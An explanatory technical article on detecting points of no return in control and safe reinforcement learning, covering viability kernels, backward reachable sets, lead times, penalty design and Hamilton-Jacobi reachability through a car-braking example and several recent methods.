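# Detecting points of no return before a learning agent reaches them

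## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is a state in which a system has not yet failed but from which every available course of action ends in failure. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not touched the wall, but neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision. The concept comes from control theory and robotics, and it also applies to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

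A learning agent often receives its penalty when it crashes, but the action that made the crash certain may have come many steps earlier. If the agent, or a monitor attached to it, could recognise the point of no return in advance, the agent could still avoid it. Engineers who know a system's equations of motion can sometimes compute which states are points of no return. Nobody has good enough equations for a hospital patient or a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects, so researchers estimate these states from data instead.

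### States, actions and failure

A *state* is a description of the system that, together with the agent's future actions, determines what happens next. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance from its bumper to the wall, d, and its speed, v. An *action* is what the agent chooses at a given moment, which here is how hard to brake, up to 8 m/s². A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "brake fully once the wall is nearer than 30 m" or "never brake". A *constraint* is a condition that the agent must satisfy at all times, here that d stays above zero. The *failure set* contains every state that violates the constraint.

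Let the car travel at 20 m/s. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which comes to 400/16 = 25 m. With no gap left, the car has failed. With a gap of less than 25 m it is *doomed*: it has hit nothing yet, and it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. Beyond 25 m it is *recoverable*. (At exactly 25 m it comes to rest with its bumper against the wall, and one can count that either way.)

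The 25 m figure holds only for this speed. The car needs 6.25 m to stop at 10 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s, so the distance to the wall alone does not show whether it can still stop. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use almost the same car, with slightly stronger brakes, as a test problem in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They find the boundary as above, by following the most cautious policy, which always brakes as hard as it can.

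The experiments also show why satisfying the constraint one step at a time is not enough. In one run, the controller plans only half a second ahead and satisfies the constraint at every step until the last one. It predicts no collision within that half second, so it drives on, and it starts to brake at full force only when the crash is already certain.

### Two descriptions of one boundary

One can describe the boundary between recoverable and doomed states from either side. From the safe side, the *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever. In the notation of Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, slightly simplified, it is

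V = { x : for some policy π, x_t ∉ F at every time t ≥ 0 }

where F is the failure set and x_t is the state at time t of a system that starts in x and follows π. From the other side, the *backward reachable set* contains the states from which failure is unavoidable:

B = { x : for every policy π, x_t ∈ F at some time t ≥ 0 }

Each definition is the logical negation of the other, so every state belongs to exactly one of the two sets. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) describes them as complements. B includes the failure set, and the doomed states are the states in B that are outside the failure set.

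The word "backward" refers to the method of finding B, which starts from the failure set and keeps adding states from which every action leads into the set found so far. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may be unable to avoid a collision, so all the states inside the cave belong to B. The states outside the cave from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in also belong to B.

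Both definitions cover an infinite time horizon, but practical calculations often use a finite one. Suppose a program checks only whether full braking keeps the car at 24 m from hitting the wall within the next second. In that second the car covers 16 m and slows to 12 m/s, so the program reports no collision. But the car is then 8 m from the wall and needs 9 m to stop. A check with a short horizon can therefore classify a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable, and the faster the car, the longer the horizon has to be.

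The term "backward reachable set" is used in two nearly opposite senses. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) notes that it can mean the states from which an agent cannot avoid entering a target, or the states from which it *can* steer into the target. The first meaning suits a target that is an obstacle, and the second suits a goal. In the wall example, the second meaning includes every car moving towards the wall, even one a kilometre away, so an alarm based on it would sound on every approach. *VBOC* (2023), a method for robot arms, uses the second meaning, and its target is the set of states in which the arm can hold still, so its backward reachable set is the *safe* region. Anyone comparing papers has to check what the target is and whether the definition uses "can" or "must".

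Doomed states go by several names. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced that term for states from which a robot will eventually hit a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. LaValle uses "region of inevitable collision", and Massiani and colleagues use "unviability kernel". In reinforcement learning and medicine, the usual name is "dead end". Yang and colleagues use "infeasible", but they define it relative to the constraint that a designer has written into the planning problem. If that constraint is too weak, a doomed car's state can count as feasible for a while.

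The everyday sense of "dead end" can also mislead. A car that cannot reverse and is stuck in a blind alley can stop and never hit anything. LaValle describes this car as trapped but leaves it out of the region of inevitable collision. Tabbara and colleagues also use the *reach-avoid set*, which contains the states from which the system can reach a target without failing on the way. The trapped car is inside the viability kernel, but it is outside the reach-avoid set if its target lies beyond the alley.

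### Two lead times

Suppose a warning sounds when the car is 60 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s. If it holds its speed, it reaches the wall in 3 s, which is the *lead time before failure*. It reaches the 25 m mark after 35 m, in 1.75 s, which is the *lead time before the boundary*. Everything that has to happen for the car to stop in time, from the driver's reaction to the build-up of pressure in the brakes, must fit into the 1.75 s. The remaining 1.25 s come too late to avoid the crash.

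The table follows the car as it approaches the wall at a constant 20 m/s. The last column gives the car's speed when it hits the wall if it starts full braking at the distance in the first column.

| Distance to the wall | Lead time before the boundary | Lead time before failure | Impact speed with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.75 s | 3.0 s | no impact |
| 30 m | 0.25 s | 1.5 s | no impact |
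| 24 m | none (passed 0.05 s ago) | 1.2 s | 4 m/s |
| 16 m | none (passed 0.45 s ago) | 0.8 s | 12 m/s |
| 9 m | none (passed 0.8 s ago) | 0.45 s | 16 m/s |

A detector that always sounds at 24 m can never prevent a collision, but it would look respectable in a test that counted only the time between alarm and crash, because it always warns 1.2 s ahead. The lead time before the failure and the lead time before the boundary can differ by far more than they do here. LaValle's aeroplane may fly on for some distance inside the cave, and any alarm during that flight comes before the failure but after the boundary.

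An agent's actions still matter once failure is certain. If the car brakes fully from 24 m, the square of its speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 8 × 24 = 16, so it hits the wall at 4 m/s instead of 20, with 4 percent of the energy it would have had without braking. It also hits the wall later, after 2 s instead of 1.2, so the lead time before failure depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

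A yes-or-no label can't help the agent choose among these outcomes, because all of them are collisions. The agent needs to measure how bad a failure is, or at least how far past the boundary it has gone. The safety value function gives, for each state, the smallest distance to failure on the best available future. Past the boundary this value is negative, as it is for the car at 24 m, which is 1 m short of the distance it needs. Yang and colleagues use a quantity of this kind in training. Their method improves the policy's reward inside the recoverable region, but outside it the method drops the reward and reduces the predicted overshoot.

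How much is lost at the boundary also depends on how people define the failure set. If a collision counts as a failure only above 5 m/s, the car at 24 m can still avoid failure, and the boundary moves in to about 23.4 m. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) allows for systems that carry on after violating a constraint and later become safe again. But once a system has left the viability kernel, it cannot get back without failing first.

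### The best possible recovery and the agent's own

A state is in the viability kernel if *some* policy avoids failure from it, whether or not the agent has that policy. If the car has an automatic system that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. Between 25 m and 50 m the car is recoverable, but this system will crash it every time. Similarly, a driver who brakes fully but takes one second to react will crash from any distance under 45 m.

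So there are two boundaries, one for the best possible policy and one for the policy the agent is following. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the region in which a given policy stays safe is by definition a subset of the maximum region, which belongs to the best possible policy. The second boundary also moves as the agent learns. Yang and colleagues mapped the safe region of a braking policy at several points during its training. After 10 iterations it was small, and fast-moving cars crashed from states in which a competent policy would have stopped them. After 10,000 iterations it nearly matched the maximum region, so a state from which the agent could not avoid a crash early in training could be safe for it later.

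One successful escape shows that a state is recoverable, but showing that it is doomed requires ruling out every escape, which a long run of failed attempts does not do. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* describes this problem for a program that can test only a finite number of manoeuvres. If one of them works, the state is certainly not an inevitable collision state, but if none works, the program may still be wrong to call it one. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, which concerns cars, states that most motion-planning algorithms cannot determine whether an escape trajectory exists.

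This affects how to read a *recoverability estimate*, a learned prediction of whether an agent can still return to safety. If the training data record what one policy managed to do, the estimate is about that policy. Sometimes that is the estimate one needs, as with a *safety filter*, a monitor that replaces the agent's proposed action with one from a *recovery policy*, which aims only to avoid or leave danger. The filter has to act before the recovery policy's own boundary. If that policy is the gentle 4 m/s² brake, a filter that steps in at 40 m is too late, even though an ideal driver would still have 0.75 s to spare. But a claim that nothing could have saved a patient concerns the best possible treatment, and records of what doctors did support it much less directly.

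### False alarms, missed alarms and chance

A detector raises a *false alarm* when it classifies a recoverable state as doomed, and produces a *missed alarm* when it classifies a doomed state as recoverable. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, setting the boundary at 30 m leaves a 5 m margin for worn brakes or a bad distance reading, but it also interrupts drivers who would have braked safely at 27 m.

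Even with exact equations, the problem remains because computers usually solve them on a grid of sample states. For viability kernels, Tabbara and colleagues warn that the computed set can be too large in some places and too small in others, and that it may class unsafe states as safe. They therefore compute bounds that allow for the grid error, so the resulting backward reachable set is at least as large as the true one. Wetzlinger and Althoff likewise use outer approximations when the target is something to avoid. Both methods rule out missed alarms if the model of the system is right, but they can raise false ones. When the agent has finitely many actions, Tabbara and colleagues can also bound the set from inside. This leaves a band of undecided grid cells, which their algorithm splits and checks again.

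Counting an alarm's errors is harder when the alarm changes what happens next. If the warning at 60 m makes the driver brake, there is no crash, and the record is the same whether the driver would otherwise have hit the wall or was about to brake anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a simulator, a trustworthy model, or runs in which nobody acted on the alarm.

Chance complicates the definitions. Suppose the road is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1, the driver cannot tell which, and a wet road allows only 5 m/s² of braking. The stopping distance is then 25 m on a dry road and 40 m on a wet one. At 24 m a collision is certain, and at 45 m the car can certainly avoid one. At 30 m, full braking is the best available action, and it fails one time in ten. Massiani and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, define viability as avoiding failure with probability one, so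 the car at 30 m is not viable, but its failure is not certain either. In the deterministic case every state belonged to one of two sets, but here the states between 25 m and 40 m belong to neither.

Althoff and colleagues faced this problem with robots in crowds. Nobody can predict exactly where pedestrians will walk, and a robot that treated every conceivable collision as inevitable would stop far too often. They replace the yes-or-no question with a number, one minus the highest survival probability that any of the robot's possible trajectories can achieve. (To keep the calculation manageable, they count only the most threatening object at each time step, so the number is a lower bound on the risk.) The number equals 1 exactly when the state is an inevitable collision state in the original sense. Below 1, somebody has to choose a threshold. The car at 30 m sets off the alarm at a threshold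 of 5 percent but not at 20 percent. The choice depends on how bad a collision is compared with an unnecessary stop.

It also matters whether a threshold applies to one step or to a whole run. Massiani and colleagues (2025) call a policy δ-safe if, in any viable state, it gives each action that would leave the viability kernel a probability of at most δ. A policy that meets this condition with δ at 1 percent can still have a 1 percent chance of taking such an action at each step. Over 100 steps, it would then leave the kernel with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

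### How much warning a response needs

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on what the agent means to do with it. A comfortable stop at 2 m/s² has to begin 100 m from the wall, 5 s away at the car's initial speed, while an emergency stop can begin as late as 25 m. Tightening the seat belts is still worth doing at 24 m, when the car can no longer stop before the wall.

Fusion researchers face the same choice with disruptions in tokamaks, ring-shaped devices that hold hot plasma in magnetic fields. A disruption can put severe heat and electromagnetic loads on the device's walls. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) notes that triggering a system to limit the damage takes only a short warning, while a controlled shutdown that avoids the disruption takes substantially more. In the damage-limiting system at the ITER reactor,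 shattered pellets are meant to reach the plasma about 12 milliseconds after activation (ITER, *Disruption mitigation*). *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) treats that system as the backup to prevention.

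## Computing and learning viable states in small model systems

When a system has few enough states to list, the *viability kernel algorithm* finds exactly those from which failure is unavoidable. It starts with the set of all non-failure states. It removes each state in which no action leads to a state still in the set, and repeats this until a pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the viability kernel.

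### The algorithm on a small grid

A car d whole squares from a wall moves at v squares per step, where v is a whole number from 0 (stopped) to 3. In each step, the driver changes v by at most 1, and then d falls by the new v. If d drops below 0, the car has hit the wall.

At (d, v) = (0, 2), the hardest braking still leaves a speed of 1, and the car has no square left to move into. At (0, 3) and (1, 3), braking leaves a speed of 2, but fewer than two squares remain. The first pass removes these three states. It keeps (0, 1), where the car can stop on the spot, and (2, 3), where braking leads to (0, 2), a state in which the car has not yet hit the wall. The second pass removes (2, 3) because (0, 2) is no longer in the set and the car would hit the wall at once if it held its speed at 3. The third pass removes nothing. From (3, 3), for example, the car can brake to (1, 2), then to (0, 1),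 and then stop.

| Distance d | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | viable | removed in pass 1 | removed in pass 1 |
| 1 | viable | viable | removed in pass 1 |
| 2 | viable | viable | removed in pass 2 |
| 3 or more | viable | viable | viable |

A direct calculation gives the same result. Braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 squares, which is 0, 1 and 3 for speeds 1, 2 and 3.

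The number of the pass in which a state drops out is also the most steps the car can last from that state. From (0, 2), every action ends in the wall on the next step. From (2, 3), the car lasts two steps if it brakes and one if it doesn't. In general, a state drops out in pass k when its best action leads to a state that dropped out in pass k − 1, so the car can last one step longer from it. The pass number is therefore the longest possible lead time before failure for an alarm that sounds in a doomed state.

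Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write one pass as

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

where K_0 is the set of states that have not failed, and Pre(K) contains the states from which some action leads into K with certainty. They prove that these sets shrink to the viability kernel under mild conditions, chiefly that the range of actions is bounded and that small changes in state or action cause only small changes in what follows. When the states form a continuum, though, every pass may remove a little more, and a program has to stop somewhere. After k passes the set guarantees safety for only k steps, so a program that stopped after one pass on the grid would class (2, 3) as safe.

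### When the grid gets too big

Each dimension added to the state multiplies the number of grid points. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues used a grid of 401 by 301 points, about 120,000 in total, for a simplified satellite whose state is its distance from the planet and its speed towards or away from it. A grid of that size is easy to handle. A robot arm with three joints has a six-dimensional state, with an angle and a speed for each joint. At 400 points per dimension, its grid would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ points and take up about four petabytes at one byte per point.

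*VBOC* avoids the grid by computing states that lie exactly on the boundary. An optimisation program fixes part of the arm's starting state and pushes the rest as far as possible in a chosen direction, such as towards higher joint speeds, while requiring that the arm can still come to rest without exceeding its limits on angle, speed and torque. The resulting state must be on the boundary, because if a state slightly further in that direction were also viable, the program would have returned it instead. A neural network then learns the shape of the boundary from many such states.

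The method also uses a property of robot arms. If the arm can stop safely from some combination of joint speeds, it can also stop safely when all those speeds are scaled down by the same factor, because it can follow the same path in slow motion. The slow version needs torques between those of the original motion and those for holding still, so the motors can supply them as long as they can hold the arm up in every position. The viable speeds in each direction of motion therefore range from zero to a single limit. On systems with two, four and six state dimensions, VBOC was more than twice as accurate as the best earlier methods for the same computing time, or reached the same accuracy six times as fast.

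VBOC needs smooth equations of motion, so it can't handle an arm striking a perfectly rigid surface. It also assumes that the arm can come to a stop from every viable state. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table, but not for an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air.

### Learning how many safe actions are left

An agent that doesn't have the system's equations can only try actions and observe what follows. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) use state-action pairs instead of states alone. A pair is viable if the action keeps the system inside the viability kernel, and the *viable set* contains all such pairs. This set is more useful to an agent than a list of viable states because it also identifies which actions keep the system viable. On the grid, (3, 2) is a viable state, but the car stays viable only if it brakes or holds its speed, because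 accelerating takes it to (0, 3), which is outside the kernel.

The paper's safety measure is the number of viable actions in a state, or the size of the viable range when actions are continuous. For a car on the grid at speed 2, the measure is three when the wall is six or more squares away, two at three to five squares, one at one or two squares, and zero at the wall. The count drops before the agent reaches the boundary, so it can serve as an early warning, unlike a yes-or-no label, which changes only at the boundary. It also shows how precisely the agent has to act. In the paper's pen-and-paper example, a spaceship hovers over ground where gravity gets stronger as it descends. Just above the height at which a crash becomes unavoidable, only one thrust setting keeps the ship from crashing, and it can no longer climb.

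To learn the measure, the agent takes an action and assigns a value to that state-action pair. The value is zero if the system fails, and otherwise it is the agent's current estimate of the number of viable actions in the state it has reached. The effect of a failure therefore spreads to earlier states one step at a time. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between samples and estimates the uncertainty, extends these values to pairs the agent has not tried. Heim and colleagues prove that in a finite system, with unlimited random sampling, the estimates for states from which failure is unavoidable fall to zero in order of how many steps remain before failure, which is also the order in which the viability kernel algorithm removes those states.

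The agent needs two estimates of the viable set, one optimistic and one cautious. It calculates values from the optimistic estimate, because if it wrongly gives a viable pair the value zero, it may never try that pair again. It then takes the action it is least certain about among those the cautious estimate allows.

Heim and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. The first was a spaceship with a continuous range of heights and thrusts that could change its thrust only once per second. They deliberately started with a bad estimate of the viable set, most of which lay outside the true set. After 250 samples, the estimate nearly matched the true set, and about 20 samples (8 percent) had ended in a crash. The second system was a runner modelled as a weight on a springy leg. It chooses the angle of its leg once per stride and fails if it falls or reverses direction. After 500 samples,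 the estimate was slightly cautious but covered nearly the whole viable set, again with 8 percent failures.

### Whether the agent has to cross the boundary

The springy runner's failures were concentrated on one edge of the viable set. The measure drops abruptly there, because some leg angles would put the foot below ground at the start of the step, so the agent had to fail many times to locate the border. On most edges, the measure shrinks smoothly towards zero, so the Gaussian process could extrapolate it and the agent found the border with very few failures or none.

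So an agent can learn parts of the boundary without crossing it, but only if it already knows something about the system. Here the agent knew roughly how quickly the measure changes from one state to the next. Heim and colleagues took that knowledge from a simulation of a runner with a 20 percent softer spring. Without such knowledge, the task is impossible. For example, two cars on the grid could behave identically up to speed 2, but one has brakes that stop working at speed 3. A driver who has never gone faster than 2 has the same experience in both, although (3, 3) is viable in one car and doomed in the other. To tell the cars apart, the driver has to rely on something else, such as a crash, an assumption about brakes, someone else's records, or a mentor.

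The agent may not need to learn the whole boundary, however. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider an agent that already has a *nominal policy*, the policy it would follow if safety were no concern. A safety constraint replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For the resulting policy to be safe and as close as possible to the nominal one, the constraint must, in each state, permit the viable action nearest to the nominal action and forbid every non-viable action that is at least as close. Massiani et al. call these non-viable actions the *critical set* and prove that the constraint can be wrong about everything else. It can even permit actions that lead to certain failure, as long as the agent would never choose them. If the nominal policy is already safe, the critical set is empty and the agent doesn't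 need to learn a constraint.

This suggests a simple way to explore: follow the nominal policy wherever the current constraint permits it. The agent then keeps running into the critical set until it learns to exclude it. Massiani and colleagues tried this on the hovering spaceship with a simple nominal rule for the thrust and a cautious first guess at the constraint. In 20 episodes of at most ten steps, the agent collected 196 samples and crashed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final actions differed from the best safe ones by 2 percent of the thrust range on average and 10 percent at most, but its constraint left out 43 percent of the viable set. When they replaced the nominal rule with random thrusts, so that every part of the boundary mattered, the agent found all but 9 percent of the viable set with 197 samples.

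The agent crashed four times in 196 samples, a much lower rate than the 8 percent in the earlier spaceship test, but that test started from a deliberately bad estimate and this one from a cautious guess. The agent still had to crash to learn. Its constraint would also be a poor general alarm because it would forbid many safe actions under another policy. The critical set changes whenever the nominal policy does, and in reinforcement learning the policy changes constantly.

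### Penalties that mark the boundary

Many designers of reinforcement learning systems subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails, instead of modeling safety separately. They find the size of the penalty by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues show why a penalty can be enough and how large it has to be.

A reinforcement learning agent estimates the *value* of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. Suppose that every doomed state leads to failure within at most T steps, and that failure costs a penalty p. The best policy can delay the penalty but not escape it, so it loses at least pγ^T. The value of a doomed state is then at most

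R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^T

where R is the largest reward available per step in a doomed state. A larger p pushes this bound down without limit. In a viable state the agent can choose a policy that never pays the penalty, so the value there cannot fall below a fixed level, however large p is. Above some finite penalty, every doomed state is therefore worth less than every viable one. An optimal agent then never leaves the viability kernel, and anyone who has the value function can recover the kernel by choosing a threshold between the two groups.

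On the grid, with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 and no other reward, the viable states have value 0. The three states with one step left have value −90, and (2, 3), with two steps left, has value −81. The values therefore give the pass numbers as well as the boundary. The method is weakest for the doomed states with the most time left, because their values lie closest to the threshold. For the simplified satellite, with γ = 0.6 and a penalty of 1, the threshold must lie between −0.0054 and 0, so a small error in a learned value could move a state to the wrong side.

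The penalty for failure must grow exponentially with the time between the point of no return and the failure. In one example, a robot drives along a shelf, losing one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge, it gains one point per unit of time while it falls. With the paper's settings, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed about 4.4 when the fall lasts one time unit, and about 295 when it lasts five. If the penalty is smaller, the robot scores higher by driving off the shelf. A designer who can recognise doomed states early, and applies the penalty there instead of at the crash, can use a much smaller penalty.

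The necessary penalty also depends on the ordinary reward. If the satellite receives no reward other than the penalty for crashing or drifting out of radio range, any penalty above zero works. When it earned one point for being near its target distance, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because some doomed satellites collected points as they flew past. When it lost points for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty had to be 136, because those losses made some viable states unattractive.

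The proof covers only deterministic systems and exact value functions. A neural network adjusts its estimates for many states at once, so a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort the values inside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case. An agent that learns from penalties also has to fail before it receives them.

Even an agent that stays inside the kernel may run along its edge, where one disturbed action can make failure unavoidable. *Entropy regularization*, a common technique in reinforcement learning, can keep the agent further from the edge by adding a bonus for policies that spread their choices over many actions. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. In a state with n viable actions, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most ln n. On the grid at speed 2, that maximum falls from 1.10 at six squares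 from the wall to 0.69 and then to 0 as the car approaches. Massiani and colleagues argue in *Viability of Future Actions* that such an agent avoids both states with few safe actions and states that lead to them, because it adds up the bonus over its whole future.

The agents were trained without disturbances and then tested with random noise added to their actions. In one task, the agent earned more reward the closer a pendulum leaned to 40 degrees, an angle from which the motor was too weak to recover. At higher temperatures the agent held the pendulum closer to upright, and the pendulum withstood stronger noise before falling past 90 degrees. A simulated one-legged hopper also withstood more noise at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still. Experiments show that the extra distance protects against noise, but so far no theorem establishes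 this.

The entropy bonus also weakens the guarantee from penalties. A policy optimized with the bonus gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. But with a large enough finite penalty, the most probable action in each viable state is safe, and an agent that always takes that action stays in the kernel. The penalty needed rises with the temperature, because a higher temperature increases the bonus, which can eventually outweigh any fixed penalty.

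### Failures in a model and failures in old data

Two methods from 2026 reduce the number of crashes during learning by getting information about failure partly from sources other than real crashes. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, in which most crashes happen inside a learned model. The method trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and treats the model as unreliable where they disagree. It then trains a safety filter on runs simulated in the model, counting entry into an unreliable region as a failure, just like a crash. In each state, the filter permits some actions and replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one. A separate policy learns the task in the real environment with the filter on. The new data make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can permit more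 actions.

To find the boundary, the method gathers much of its simulated experience from states shortly before a failure. It restarts failed runs from 10 to 50 steps before the failure in one task, and from 20 to 100 steps before it in the other. The range is a rough guess at the longest time a run can continue from a doomed state before failing, which is the largest pass number in the viability kernel algorithm. States from further back should still be recoverable.

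In the first task, a cart has to carry an upright pole almost to the end of its track without dropping it or overrunning the track. In the second, a simulated two-legged walker with a 17-dimensional state has to keep its height and the tilt of its torso within limits. The walker passes a point of no return when it jumps too hard, because once it has left the ground, nothing it does can keep it below the height limit. Over ten runs of each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods, two of them designed for safety. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run. Among the safety methods, it earned the highest reward on the cart task and about as much as the better of the other two on the walker task. A method that ignored safety earned more on both tasks.

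The failure count starts only after the data for the first model has been collected, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, all without safety constraints. Eisele and colleagues gave the competing methods the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison between methods is fair. But the low totals leave out any crashes during this initial data collection, which a robot starting from nothing would also suffer. The method suits cases where logs already exist or where early crashes do little damage.

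In Wang and Zhang's method, monotone viability learning, the agent learns only from existing records. The method carries out the viability kernel algorithm with neural networks in place of the grid. It begins by counting every recorded state without a violation as viable. In each round, it labels a recorded step as good if the step caused no violation and led to a state still in the viable set. A network learns to predict these labels, and the method removes states whose predicted chance of a good step is too low.

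If the network keeps a doomed state by mistake, a later round can still remove it, but a viable state removed by mistake never returns, and the error can spread. On the grid, wrongly removing (1, 2) would leave the car at (3, 3) without a safe action, so the next round would remove (3, 3) as well. Wang and Zhang therefore don't let round k remove any state from which the records contain k safe steps in a row. When they switched this protection off in tests on eight robot tasks, violations rose and rewards fell.

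They checked the boundary itself on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. Their method learned from fixed records containing 200,000 steps, and a fine grid supplied the reference answer. They compared the method with FISOR, which also learns from fixed records, and FVI, which uses the car's known equations. Both FISOR and FVI rely on discounted safety values, which the next section explains.

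| Method | Overlap with the reference safe set | Missed alarms | False alarms | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone viability learning | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Wang and Zhang's method matches the reference most closely, but FISOR is the only one of the three whose rate of missed alarms rounds to zero at two decimal places. If a collision is much worse than an unnecessary turn, FISOR's boundary may be the better one to use.

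On 17 benchmark tasks with simulated robots and cars, only monotone viability learning and GSCO, out of seven methods, stayed within the permitted number of violations every time. Violations averaged 3 to 4 percent of the limit for monotone viability learning and 7 to 15 percent for GSCO. Monotone viability learning also earned more reward on average than GSCO, though some of the other methods earned even more by exceeding the limit. These tasks measure violations but don't test whether the learned boundary is in the right place. When the policy's proposed action fails the safety check, the agent compares it with nine slight variations and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if none of them passes.

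Because the method learns from what earlier drivers did, it can recognise an escape only if the escape appears often enough in their records. If every driver who reached (3, 3) on the grid held the speed at 3 and crashed, the method would class that state as doomed, even though a driver who braked would have stopped at the wall.

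## Checking learned estimates against exact ones for a simulated car

Wang and Zhang could count the errors in their learned boundary because they had the exact one from a fine grid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) makes the same kind of check on a harder problem, where the monitor observes a simulated car through images. The method learns the safety value function, which is the smallest distance to failure on the best available future. The theory of this function is called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, after the type of differential equation the function satisfies in continuous time.

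### From a margin to a value

The designer first chooses a *margin function* ℓ(s), which is negative for states in the failure set and zero or positive for all others. For the car driving at a wall, ℓ can be the distance to the wall, with negative numbers for a car that has overshot it. The value function then satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s when the agent takes action a. The worst moment of the best future comes either now or later, so V is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the agent can reach in one step.

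The car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so its value V is 35 at 60 m from the wall, 5 at 30 m and −1 at 24 m. The margin ℓ at 24 m is still 24. The points of no return are the states where V is negative but ℓ is not.

On a grid, a program can solve the equation by setting V to ℓ everywhere and then repeatedly applying the right-hand side to all states. After k passes, the states with nonnegative values are exactly those that the viability kernel algorithm keeps after k passes. The values also show each state's safety margin.

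The value function comes with a recovery policy, which in each state takes the action that leads to the highest value:

π(s) = argmax_a V(f(s, a))

This requires no demonstrations of recovery. The recovery policy also chooses an action beyond the boundary. At 24 m, it brakes fully because that limits the overshoot to 1 m, while gentler braking would increase it. A safety filter can leave the ordinary policy in control while V is positive and switch to the recovery policy when V reaches zero. Nakamura and colleagues note that engineers often set the threshold a little above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays.

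### Worst cases and averages

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also treat wind, a slippery road or another driver as an opponent who tries to cause the failure. The equation then becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a min_d V(f(s, a, d)) }

where d is the disturbance. The opponent chooses d with knowledge of the agent's current action. In the continuous-time game that Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, set out, the opponent may react to what the agent has done so far but may not use its future actions. The recovery policy now picks the action with the best worst case.

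In this game, a negative value means only that an opponent could force a crash. In the earlier example, the road is wet one time in ten, and the car then needs 40 m to stop. At 30 m the worst-case value is −10, although the car would usually stop. A filter based on this value would take over at 40 m on every road.

Averaging has the opposite fault, since it can let the filter ignore a real chance of a crash. If the first touch of the brakes reveals whether the road is wet, the average value at 30 m is about 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5. The filter does nothing because this value is positive, although one car in ten will crash. Nakamura and colleagues use such an average when their learned model predicts several possible next states, and they suggest using the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative.

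### Why learning needs a discount

The safety Bellman equation can have more than one solution, which matters much more in learning than on a grid. For example, a parked car with margin 1 that will stay parked should have value 1, but the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. A grid program gets the right answer by starting from V = ℓ, but a neural network starts from arbitrary numbers, and if its first estimate is −5, every update returns −5.

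Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the discounted form that most later work uses:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

One can read the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues after the current step. If the episode ends, the current margin is the final score. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the estimate rises from −5 to −4.4 at the first update, passes zero at the eighteenth, and approaches 1, which is now the only solution.

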